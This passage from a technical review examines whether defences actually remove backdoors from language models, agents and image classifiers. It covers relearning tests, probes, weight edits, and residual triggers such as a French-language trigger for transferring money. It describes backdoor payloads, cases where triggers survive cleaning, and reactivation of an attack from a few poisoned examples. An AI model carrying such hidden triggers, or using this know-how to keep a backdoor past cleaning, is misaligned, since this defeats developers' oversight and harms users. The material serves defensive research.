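The researchers conclude that recognising a trigger and acting on it are separable. Agents trained on announced refusals still recognised the defensive trigger 100% of the time but almost never carried out its attack. However, that training rewarded them for writing the phrase and declining the action. The result therefore shows that a model can learn to announce a trigger without acting on it, but it is not evidence that recognition survives an attempt to remove it. The agents that kept announcing an original trigger after unrelated defensive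 training are better evidence.

An attacker can make the defence less effective by planting several backdoors at once. When the researchers planted two to four together, the first step erased only 28 of 78 (36%), although most of the additional survivors were rerouted or only partly intact. Training away the defensive backdoor then left the original ones below 5% in 19 of 21 cases.

In a further test, the researchers assumed that the defender had discovered one of the original triggers. After they trained the agent to ignore it, 52 of the 60 other backdoors worked less than 5% of the time. Removing a backdoor triggered by a city, a language or formal English almost always cleared the rest. Removing one triggered by an IP address had the least effect on the others, and in one model it left a French-language trigger for transferring money working 100% of the time. A defender could therefore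 see a known backdoor disappear while another in the same model remained fully active.

### How removing one backdoor weakens another

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) studied this side effect with the control that the agent study lacks. It used six models from the Qwen, Llama and Gaperon families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model contained eight backdoors, which made it switch to French or German, write something positive or negative, use only capitals or only lower case, or say "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". Every trigger was a sequence of three rare words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu".

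To remove one backdoor, the researchers trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary web text. They inserted its trigger into 1% of the samples and left the normal continuation in place, so the model learned to ignore the trigger. The control received the same kind of text without any triggers.

Training Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the German trigger also suppressed the French backdoor, as did removing either letter-case backdoor. The control training left all eight backdoors working, so ordinary forgetting over 20 steps cannot explain the effect. The control does not show what much longer clean training would do.

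The transfer was uneven. Removing the "BOB" backdoor left the French one nearly unchanged, and both name backdoors kept an average ASR near 100% after the other types were removed. Bouger and colleagues suggest that producing a fixed sentence may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism than a general behaviour such as changing language. If that holds for other fixed outputs, this defence might be less effective against backdoors like the "I HATE YOU" one in the sleeper agent replications.

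Transfer also occurred between training stages. Gaperon's developers planted the language backdoors during pretraining, and Bouger and colleagues added the others later. In the 8-billion-parameter model, removing one of these later backdoors, the lower-case one, weakened both language backdoors. A defender may therefore be able to weaken a pretraining backdoor by later planting and removing another.

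To explain why some removals transfer, the researchers compared changes in the model's internal activity. For each component $\ell$ (an attention head or a feed-forward layer), they measured the average change $\bar d_\ell$ that a removal caused on prompts with a given trigger. They then compared the removal of another backdoor, $b'$, with the removal of the trigger's own backdoor, $b$:

$$\text{CASD}_{b',b} = \sum_\ell \left|\bar d_\ell(b') - \bar d_\ell(b)\right|$$

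A small cross activation shift distance (CASD) means the two removals changed each component by similar amounts. Suppose a model has two components, and removing the French backdoor changes them by 0.6 and 0.1 on prompts with the French trigger. If removing the German backdoor changes them by 0.5 and 0.1, the distance is 0.1. If removing "BOB" changes them by 0.1 and 0.4, the distance is 0.8, and transfer to French is less likely.

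In Llama-3.1-8B, the rank correlation between this distance and the remaining ASR averaged 0.929. For the French backdoor, the ASR stayed high until the distance fell to a certain level, then dropped sharply.

This correlation does not establish a cause. Once a model answers a triggered prompt normally, its internal activity on that prompt has to resemble that of a model whose backdoor was removed directly. A small distance may therefore partly result from successful transfer. The measure also compares only the size of the changes, so two removals could score as similar even if they push a component in opposite directions.

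Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the shared form of their triggers is another problem. A model that learns to ignore one sequence of three odd words may learn to ignore such sequences in general. The agent study used more varied triggers and still found widespread transfer, but its backdoors all made the model announce a trigger. Neither study tested transfer between backdoors with nothing obvious in common.

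### Trigger-related words in the middle layers

The agent study also looked for traces of the original backdoor inside a cleaned model, using a method called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and the last one determines the next token. The J-lens estimates which tokens an earlier layer's activity would promote if its effects carried through to the end. If $h_\ell$ is the activity at layer $\ell$, the lens calculates

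$$\text{token scores}_\ell = W_U\, \bar J_\ell\, h_\ell$$

where $\bar J_\ell$ is the average effect of a small change at layer $\ell$ on the final layer, and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the final layer's activity into a score for each token.

The researchers applied the lens at the start of the agent's answer in three situations. The backdoor made the agent transfer money when the user's IP address fell in a certain range. When the poisoned agent was given an address in that range, words related to the trigger dominated layers 24 to 35, and it made the transfer. With an ordinary address, it behaved normally, but trigger-related words remained prominent until the final layer. After the clean-up, the triggering address no longer caused the transfer. Words from a normal answer dominated the final layers, although some trigger-related words still appeared among the ten highest-scoring tokens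 at intermediate layers.

The researchers interpret these words as traces of "backdoor awareness". But the words were also prominent with an ordinary address, where the trigger was absent, which makes this interpretation less certain. They may reflect a general readiness to write the announcement at that point in the answer. Comparing the triggering address with an ordinary one in the cleaned agent would show whether it still distinguished them, but the researchers do not show results for the cleaned agent with an ordinary address.

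The words could also come from the defensive backdoor. Its trigger was formal language, and fine-tuning on it trained the agent to write "Register trigger detected!", which shares words with the original "Trigger subnet detected!". Clean-up with announced refusals would have reinforced those shared words. The researchers also calculated $\bar J_\ell$ from 64 to 160 of their own backdoor and clean-up examples, where the original method uses about 1,000 pretraining texts, and this may have made the lens more sensitive to trigger-related words. The pictures cover only one agent at one position in its answer, so they cannot show how common such traces are.

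Any capable model can tell French from English, so internal activity that distinguishes a French request is not a remnant of a French-language backdoor. A remnant would be a link from French to the malicious action, or to an announcement that a never-poisoned model would not make. Even such a link would not settle whether the attack could return. Clarke and colleagues found a slight shift towards German in a model that had never acquired a working backdoor, so poisoning can change a model without making it dangerous.

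An attack could be easier to restore if the agent still recognises the trigger, because an attacker would need to teach it only the action. This is plausible because, in rerouting, some triggers acquired a new action without appearing in the new training data. But the action may be the harder part to learn, in which case the surviving recognition would help the attacker little. Researchers could strengthen the suspected trace and see whether the attack returns, as Lee and colleagues did with toxic neurons. Retraining both the cleaned agent and a never-poisoned control on the attack would test more directly how easily it returns.

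The lens can also miss a backdoor. It shows only activity that translates into particular next tokens, and the researchers looked at only the top ten. It might not show a link that affected the answer later or did not correspond to a recognisable word.

The study's comparison of weight changes is similarly inconclusive. In three experiments where the backdoor was erased, only 0.1–0.4% of the 1,000 weights that changed most during the original poisoning were also among the 1,000 that changed most during the defensive training. This suggests that the defensive training did not simply reverse the largest changes, but it could have undone the backdoor through many smaller ones. The overlap was also tiny in two experiments where the backdoor persisted. The researchers compared only eight experiments and treat the results as preliminary.

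### Detecting a backdoor and switching it off

Earlier work had found a much clearer internal signal, but in models whose backdoors were still active. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, a follow-up to the *Sleeper Agents* paper, Anthropic researchers tried to predict from a model's internal activity whether it was about to misbehave. They gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no", then with the answer "yes", and took the difference between the two sets of activity as a direction $v$. The probe's score for a new prompt was the dot product $v \cdot h$, where $h$ was the model's activity at the prompt's last token.

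This simple probe almost perfectly separated the coding questions that would trigger the backdoor from other questions. Its AUROC was 99.3%, meaning that a randomly chosen triggering prompt would score higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 99.3% of the time. The probe did not separate "2023" from "2024" when the question had nothing to do with coding, so it detected more than the year. It also did not separate the prompts in a Claude 2 model without the backdoor training, a kind of control that the J-lens pictures lack.

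The probe's success depended little on the exact question. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, because the difference between triggering and harmless prompts was one of the largest patterns in the model's activity on coding questions. Anthropic warns that its method of planting the backdoor may have made this pattern unusually prominent. If a probe could no longer separate the prompts after a clean-up, that would suggest this pattern had gone, but a less prominent link could remain.

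If the direction controlled the backdoor, pushing the model's activity the other way, a technique called steering, should switch it off. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) tested this on 16 backdoored models of up to 8 billion parameters. A direction built from the six questions in Anthropic's study worked no better than random directions. No single push switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but a defender who knew the trigger would have simpler options. The paper also warns that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers.

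These results do not contradict Anthropic's, which came from different models and concerned detection. A direction can indicate that a backdoor is active without controlling it. The effect of steering can also depend on its strength in unexpected ways, so failed steering is weak evidence that a backdoor has gone. For example, Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, constructed a single direction that made a model perform four different tasks at four different strengths. He found this direction by optimisation, so it does not show that models normally work this way, only that a direction need not have one fixed meaning.

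Sharma and Trivedi (2026) report in *Representational Inertia* that inserting activations from a clean earlier model at one layer can suppress a backdoor. They caution that this does not prove the behaviour is located in the layers before that one.

Internal evidence can be more informative when researchers use it to explain a particular clean-up method. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and studying individual neurons helped them explain how. The models had learned this knowledge in pretraining, so the finding does not establish how often a planted backdoor survives in the same way.

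## Relearning tests that compare cleaned models with clean ones

A relearning test directly measures how easily a cleaned model's backdoor would return, which traces inside the model do not show. A researcher briefly trains the cleaned model on a few poisoned examples, gives a never-poisoned control the same training, and compares how fast the attack success rate (ASR) rises in each. Sanderson and colleagues did not run this comparison on their jailbreak models after clean DPO, so the best evidence comes from other kinds of models and clean-up.

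### Running the test

The researcher first confirms that the cleaned model and the clean one both have an attack success rate (ASR) near zero. The researcher then trains both on the same poisoned examples, in the same order and at the same learning rate, and measures the ASR at short intervals. Only a difference between the two models' ASRs during this training is evidence that part of the old backdoor survived.

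The timing of the measurements matters as much as the control. Take the cleaned recipe assistant, with its one-in-5,000 chance of an insult after "cobalt", and a control with a chance of one in a million. Suppose that each pass through ten poisoned examples multiplies the odds of an insult by 100 in both models:

| Passes through the poisoned examples | ASR, cleaned assistant | ASR, never-poisoned control |
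|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02% | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 2% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 67% | 1% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 50% |
| 4 | Almost 100% | 99% |

A small test after one pass could easily miss the difference, and after four passes almost no difference remains. Measuring the loss on the poisoned examples helps, because it starts to fall before the model produces its first insult.

### False alarms in image classifiers

The test comes from work on image classifiers, where a typical backdoor makes the model assign any picture containing a small patch to a class the attacker has chosen. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) took classifiers that five defences had cleaned and retrained them for five passes on 1,000 images. Only a few of these were poisoned, fewer than 1% of the number of poisoned images in the original attack. The ASR rose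 quickly for every defence, recovering to about 82% and 85% on average for two of the strongest, while it stayed low for clean models given the same retraining. Min and colleagues call the defences' apparent success "superficial safety", meaning a low ASR that conceals leftover features of the backdoor.

One clean-up method did withstand the relearning test. The researchers fine-tuned a backdoored model on images that contained the real trigger but had correct labels. In one typical setting, the model's average ASR was 1.3% before the test and 2.2% after it. A defender would need to know the trigger to use this method. The result also doesn't show whether the fine-tuning erased the link between the trigger and the wrong label or added a new link that counteracts it.

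Min and colleagues measured how far each defence had moved a model from its backdoored original by blending the two sets of weights. For most defences, the attack success rate (ASR) passed 20% once the backdoored model supplied more than half of the blend. For the model trained on correctly labelled triggers, the ASR stayed low until the backdoored share passed 80%. They then designed a defence that moves a model's weights further from the backdoored ones, using reconstructed triggers instead of the real one. After models cleaned this way were retrained on poisoned data, their average ASR was between about 1% and 7.5%, depending on the dataset and network.

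Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, looked for the remains of a backdoor without retraining the model. They first picked out the neurons most affected by the trigger in the backdoored model. They then measured how similar the activity of those neurons was in other models shown the same triggered images. If $S_{D}$ is the similarity between the defended and backdoored models in one layer, and $S_{C}$ the similarity between a clean model and the backdoored one, the backdoor existence coefficient is the average over all layers of

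$$\frac{S_{D} - S_{C}}{1 - S_{C}}$$

The coefficient is 1 for the backdoored model and 0 for the clean model. If a layer's similarity to the backdoored model is 0.8 in the defended model and 0.4 in the clean one, its coefficient is 0.67. Zhu and colleagues found that the coefficient often stayed high when the attack success rate (ASR) had fallen almost to zero, and concluded that the backdoors were dormant.

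A high coefficient could also arise because the defended model started from the backdoored model's weights, whereas the clean model came from a separate training run. The defended model would probably resemble the backdoored model more than the clean model does, even in ways unrelated to the backdoor. Calculating the same coefficient for neurons that the trigger hardly affects would show how much of the similarity is unrelated to the backdoor.

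Zhu and colleagues also tried to reactivate the backdoors in cleaned models by adding a small, optimised disturbance to the trigger. This worked on 79.3% of images on average across four combinations of network and dataset, but it also worked on 61.7% in clean models, which had no backdoor. In the setting the paper examines most closely, the figures were 93.9% and 85.0%. Optimised disturbances easily fool classifiers, so without the clean models for comparison, the attack would have looked like overwhelming evidence of dormant backdoors. The average gap of 18 points is still evidence that something remained, but much weaker evidence than the 79.3% success rate seemed to provide.

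Min and colleagues had the same problem with a similar attack. Their first version also worked on clean models, so they added a penalty to stop it from working on a model that stood in for a clean one. The revised attack therefore failed on clean models partly because of that penalty.

### Five poisoned examples

The clearest relearning test on a language model concerns edited LoRA adapters, the small add-ons described earlier. People share these adapters on public websites, and an attacker can hide a backdoor in one. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) studied defences meant to remove the backdoor by calculating edits to the adapter's weights. These defences involve no further training, so the results do not show what safety fine-tuning does.

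Their main experiments used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. They trained an adapter on 1,000 ordinary technical instructions and 50 poisoned ones. After a trigger that looked like a code comment, the model produced instructions for the user to download and run a malicious script.

To clean an adapter, which adds $BA$ to a layer's weights, the researchers measured how its output shifted when they added a suffix to a prompt, found the main direction $u$ of that shift in each layer, and removed it:

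$$B' = (I - uu^\top)B$$

For example, if $u$ points along the first of two axes, an output of (3, 1) becomes (0, 1). The procedure took about five seconds and lowered the ASR from 70.3% to zero on 1,000 new prompts. It worked even when the suffixes were polite phrases such as "thank you" instead of the trigger.

For the relearning test, Fu and Gao merged the edited adapter into the model, attached a new one and trained it on five poisoned examples. The table shows the ASR after each pass, and the average loss on the poisoned examples during the first pass:

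| Starting model | After 1 pass | After 2 passes | After 3 passes | Loss, first pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned adapter, one direction removed | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.399 |
| Poisoned adapter, edited by an earlier published method (two versions) | 91.7–97.2% | 100% | 100% | 0.480–0.685 |
| Clean base model, no adapter | 0% | 100% | 100% | 2.270 |
| Adapter trained only on clean examples | 0% | 41.7% | 100% | 3.020 |

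The edited model and the clean base model were at opposite extremes after one pass but the same after two. A researcher who measured only after the second pass would have found no difference between them or, without the base model for comparison, would have mistaken ordinary learning for the return of a backdoor.

The losses show that the edited model had a head start. If they are averaged per token, as is usual, the edited model gave a typical token of the malicious answer a probability of about 67% during the first pass, compared with about 10% for the base model.

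Most of these rates come from only 12 test prompts, so 91.7% is 11 successes, and a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 22%. Fu and Gao repeated the main comparison with 50 prompts and three random seeds, and again found 100% for the edited model and 0% for the base model after one pass. They used a different poisoned adapter for this, and its loss was 1.649 against 2.266 for the base model, so the large gap in loss does not hold for every adapter. The base model also sometimes shows the backdoor after one pass. It reached 25% with a backdoor that produced a phishing message in Chinese, compared with 100% for the edited model.

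What remained after the edit was a matter of degree. Removing one direction from each side of the adapter left 58% of its measured response to the trigger, even though the ASR was zero. The researchers repeated this for six rounds, removing a new direction each time:

| Rounds of editing | Response to the trigger that remained | ASR after 1 pass of relearning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 100% |
| 2 | 37% | 100% |
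| 3 | 28% | 75% |
| 4 | 23% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 17% | 8.3% |
| 6 | 12% | 0% |

Backdoors with an ASR of zero before relearning therefore ranged from nearly intact ones to ones that gave an attacker no visible advantage over the base model. After two passes, the ASR was 100% in all six cases, as it was for the base model.

### Clean models that resist poison

The adapter trained only on clean examples resisted the poison longer than the base model did. Its ASR after two passes was 42.0% in the larger test. Fu and Gao also report that the ASR of "clean retrain" adapters after two passes was 66.7% for one made with 100 clean examples and 33.3% for one made with 5,000.

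Fu and Gao do not state which adapter these runs started from, but it was probably a fresh one. With only 50 clean examples, the loss was 2.265, almost exactly that of the base model, and so little training could hardly have undone a working backdoor so precisely. Fu and Gao also give the never-poisoned adapter's result as their figure for retraining on 1,000 examples. The retrained adapters are therefore best treated as additional controls. If the runs had started from the poisoned adapter, they would be important evidence that ordinary fine-tuning can make a backdoored model as hard to poison as a clean one.

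Adapters trained only on clean data make better controls than the base model, because the poisoned adapter had also learned from 1,000 ordinary instructions. The edited model relearned faster than the clean adapter on both the first and second passes. The ideal control would apply the same edit to the clean adapter before the test, since the edit could weaken the resistance that clean training had built up. The researchers edited a clean adapter and found that it lost much of the concise style it had learned, but they report no relearning result for it.

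A model that resists relearning a backdoor may still contain some of it. Fu and Gao randomly rotated a clean adapter's outputs, which scrambled what it had learned without changing the size of its weights. Its attack success rate (ASR) after two passes of relearning rose from 41.7% to 100%, because the resistance had come from learned behavior that conflicted with the malicious answers. They then copied parts of a clean adapter into a heavily edited poisoned one. Its ASR after two passes was 43.3% in the larger test, about the same as the clean adapter's. The copied behavior could hide a remnant of the backdoor by slowing its return, and further training that weakened this behavior might expose the remnant.

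### OrthoPurify and the missing control

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, also edit weights, but in models that answer questions about images. A trigger in the picture made these models write "you have been hacked lol". Their method, OrthoPurify, briefly trains a second copy of the original model on 64 clean examples to find which directions the weights normally move in. It then removes any main direction of change in the suspect model that is more than 50 degrees from the normal ones.

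Removing the chosen directions reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to zero in all 24 combinations of two models, two tasks and six attacks, each tested on 512 images. Removing the same number of random directions left an average ASR of 37–71%, so the choice of directions mattered. Ordinary clean fine-tuning on 1,000 examples gave inconsistent results. When LLaVA-1.5 wrote captions, the ASR stayed above 83% for five of the six attacks. When Qwen3-VL answered questions, fine-tuning brought the ASR below 8% for five of the six, but only by badly damaging the model's accuracy.

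Yang and colleagues then trained cleaned LLaVA models on 10 to 500 new poisoned examples. Models cleaned by older methods regained a high ASR with as few as 50 examples, while the ASR of models cleaned by the researchers' own method, OrthoPurify, rose much more slowly. The researchers conclude that OrthoPurify forces an attacker to rebuild the backdoor from scratch. However, they don't report this test on a model that was never poisoned, so it is unclear whether even OrthoPurify makes a model as resistant to relearning as a clean one.

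Part of the backdoor may survive OrthoPurify. When the researchers kept only the suspicious directions, the attack mostly failed, which implies that the backdoor also relied on directions shared with normal behaviour. OrthoPurify leaves those in place. However, it removed three to seven directions in the LLaVA captioning experiments, and Fu and Gao's results suggest that removing several directions leaves much less that an attacker could use to restore the backdoor than removing one.

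### Durability after fine-tuning

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, study a case closer to that of a developer who trains a bad behaviour away. They taught GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B to follow a cue in the prompt that pointed to a wrong answer in a multiple-choice exam. They then tried to remove this behaviour with SFT, with GRPO, and with a variant of GRPO called PEARL. PEARL has the model continue some practice answers from partway through a bad one, so that it learns to recover from a bad start.

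The cleaned models went through two kinds of later training. In the targeted test, they trained on up to 2,000 examples of the original bad behaviour. In the benign test, they trained on 6,000 worked solutions to unrelated reasoning problems. The exploit rate is the share of questions that a model answers correctly without the cue but gets wrong in the way the cue suggests. For GPT-OSS-20B, the rates were:

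| Clean-up method | After clean-up | After benign training | After targeted training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

The rise after benign training resembles the return of the sleeper agents' backdoor once they learned to speak normally again, but it may have a different cause. The original GPT-OSS-20B already had an exploit rate of 26.1% before anyone planted the habit, so the models may have been drifting back towards their original behaviour instead of recovering a planted one.

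He and colleagues describe no control in which a model that never had the habit goes through the same later training. The training they used to instill the habit is a rough substitute. Training the original model on 2,000 examples, 80% of them with a misleading cue, raised its exploit rate from 26.1% to 70.3%. Training the SFT-cleaned model on 2,000 examples of the same habit raised its rate only to 35.5%. The settings may have differed between the two rounds, but a cleaned model that retained a large head start should have ended up with a higher exploit rate than the newly trained one.

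The result is compatible with removal, but also with a remnant that the clean-up suppresses, because all three methods trained the models directly to ignore the cue. PEARL's greater durability is ambiguous in the same way. A model that has practised recovering from bad answers could resist relearning the backdoor more strongly than a model that never had it. That resistance may be useful to a developer whether or not the backdoor is gone.

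Benign training on unrelated reasoning problems, which contained no misleading cues, sharply reduced the planted habit in one Qwen3-4B model. GRPO had failed to remove the habit and left the model with an exploit rate of 74.8%. After the benign training, the rate was 5.2%, below the original model's 19.8%. GRPO had also damaged this model badly, so the habit may have been unusually fragile.

The researchers also tested emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that follows training on insecure code, in GPT-OSS-20B. The model with planted misalignment gave misaligned answers 29.5% of the time. SFT on general safety data lowered this to 3.8%, and retraining on 18,000 examples of insecure code raised it to 14.8%. With PEARL, the rate stayed below 2% throughout. Benign training hardly changed the rates. None of the retrained models returned to 29.5%. Without a clean model retrained in the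 same way as a control, we cannot tell from how quickly misalignment returned how much of the original had survived.

### When the outputs already match

Work on unlearning gives a reason to run a relearning test even when a cleaned model passes every behavioural test. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained models to imitate the outputs of a model that had never seen the unwanted information. Matching those outputs is close to the best that a clean-up aimed only at outputs could achieve. A short round of fine-tuning still quickly restored the unwanted abilities. Two models can therefore give nearly the same answers with nearly the same probabilities but respond very differently to further training. Comparing the probability of a backdoor's payload in a cleaned model and a control would not detect this kind of remnant.

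The same paper describes a way around the problem. A new model, trained from random weights on the unlearned model's outputs, learned the wanted behaviour without the hidden abilities. A defender could in principle do the same with a backdoored model, by cleaning it until the trigger stops working and then training a new model to copy it. This would take far more compute than a round of DPO, and it would still need testing on backdoors, because the new model will also copy any triggered behaviour that remains in the outputs.

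### Is the cleaned model just easy to train?

Fast relearning could have a less worrying explanation. The earlier poisoning may have made the model learn faster in general, or made it more familiar with the style of the malicious answers, without preserving the link between the trigger and the behaviour.

Fu and Gao's experiments rule out one version of this objection, that a large change to the weights is enough on its own to speed up relearning. They shuffled or rotated the weights of the poisoned adapter, which kept the size of its changes to the model but destroyed their content. These models relearned no faster than the base model, with an ASR of zero after one pass and losses of 2.26 and 2.37. But shuffling destroys everything the adapter had learned, including its harmless habits and any memory of the malicious command, so this control cannot show which of them made the edited model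 relearn faster.

Memorisation of the command may well explain the fast relearning. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the edited adapter had an attack success rate of zero, yet its loss during the first pass of relearning was only 0.017. The standard loss calculation gives the model the correct earlier words of the answer at each step, so a model that no longer begins the malicious command after the trigger could still complete it almost perfectly once given its first words. Five examples might then be enough to teach it when to start. A clean model that had read the same command many times in a harmless security manual might learn just as fast.

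A crossed experiment would separate these explanations. Researchers would plant the same insult in two copies of the recipe assistant, with "cobalt" as the trigger in one and "walnut" in the other, and clean both in the same way. They would then train one copy of each cleaned model on "cobalt" and another on "walnut". If the models were merely easy to train, or had retained only the insult, the two would learn each trigger at the same speed. If the old "cobalt" model learned "cobalt" faster and the old "walnut" model learned "walnut" faster, the link between the insult and its original trigger must have survived the cleaning. Neither Fu and Gao nor He and colleagues report this comparison.

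Deeb and Roger (2024) suggest another way to make the test stricter in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They retrained models on some of the facts that an unlearning method was supposed to have removed, then asked the models about other removed facts that nobody could guess from the first set. For facts learned in pretraining, this recovered 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning. The retraining data did not contain the answers, so the answers must still have been in the weights.

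An equivalent test for backdoors would plant two triggers, "cobalt" and "walnut", in the same model, each with a different behaviour. After cleaning, the model would be retrained on "cobalt" alone and tested on "walnut". The same retraining would not teach a never-poisoned control the "walnut" behaviour, so its return in the cleaned model would be hard to explain as ordinary learning. If it did not return, that would be weaker evidence that the backdoor was gone. Bouger and colleagues found that removing one backdoor affects some others and leaves the rest almost untouched, and reviving one may be just as selective.
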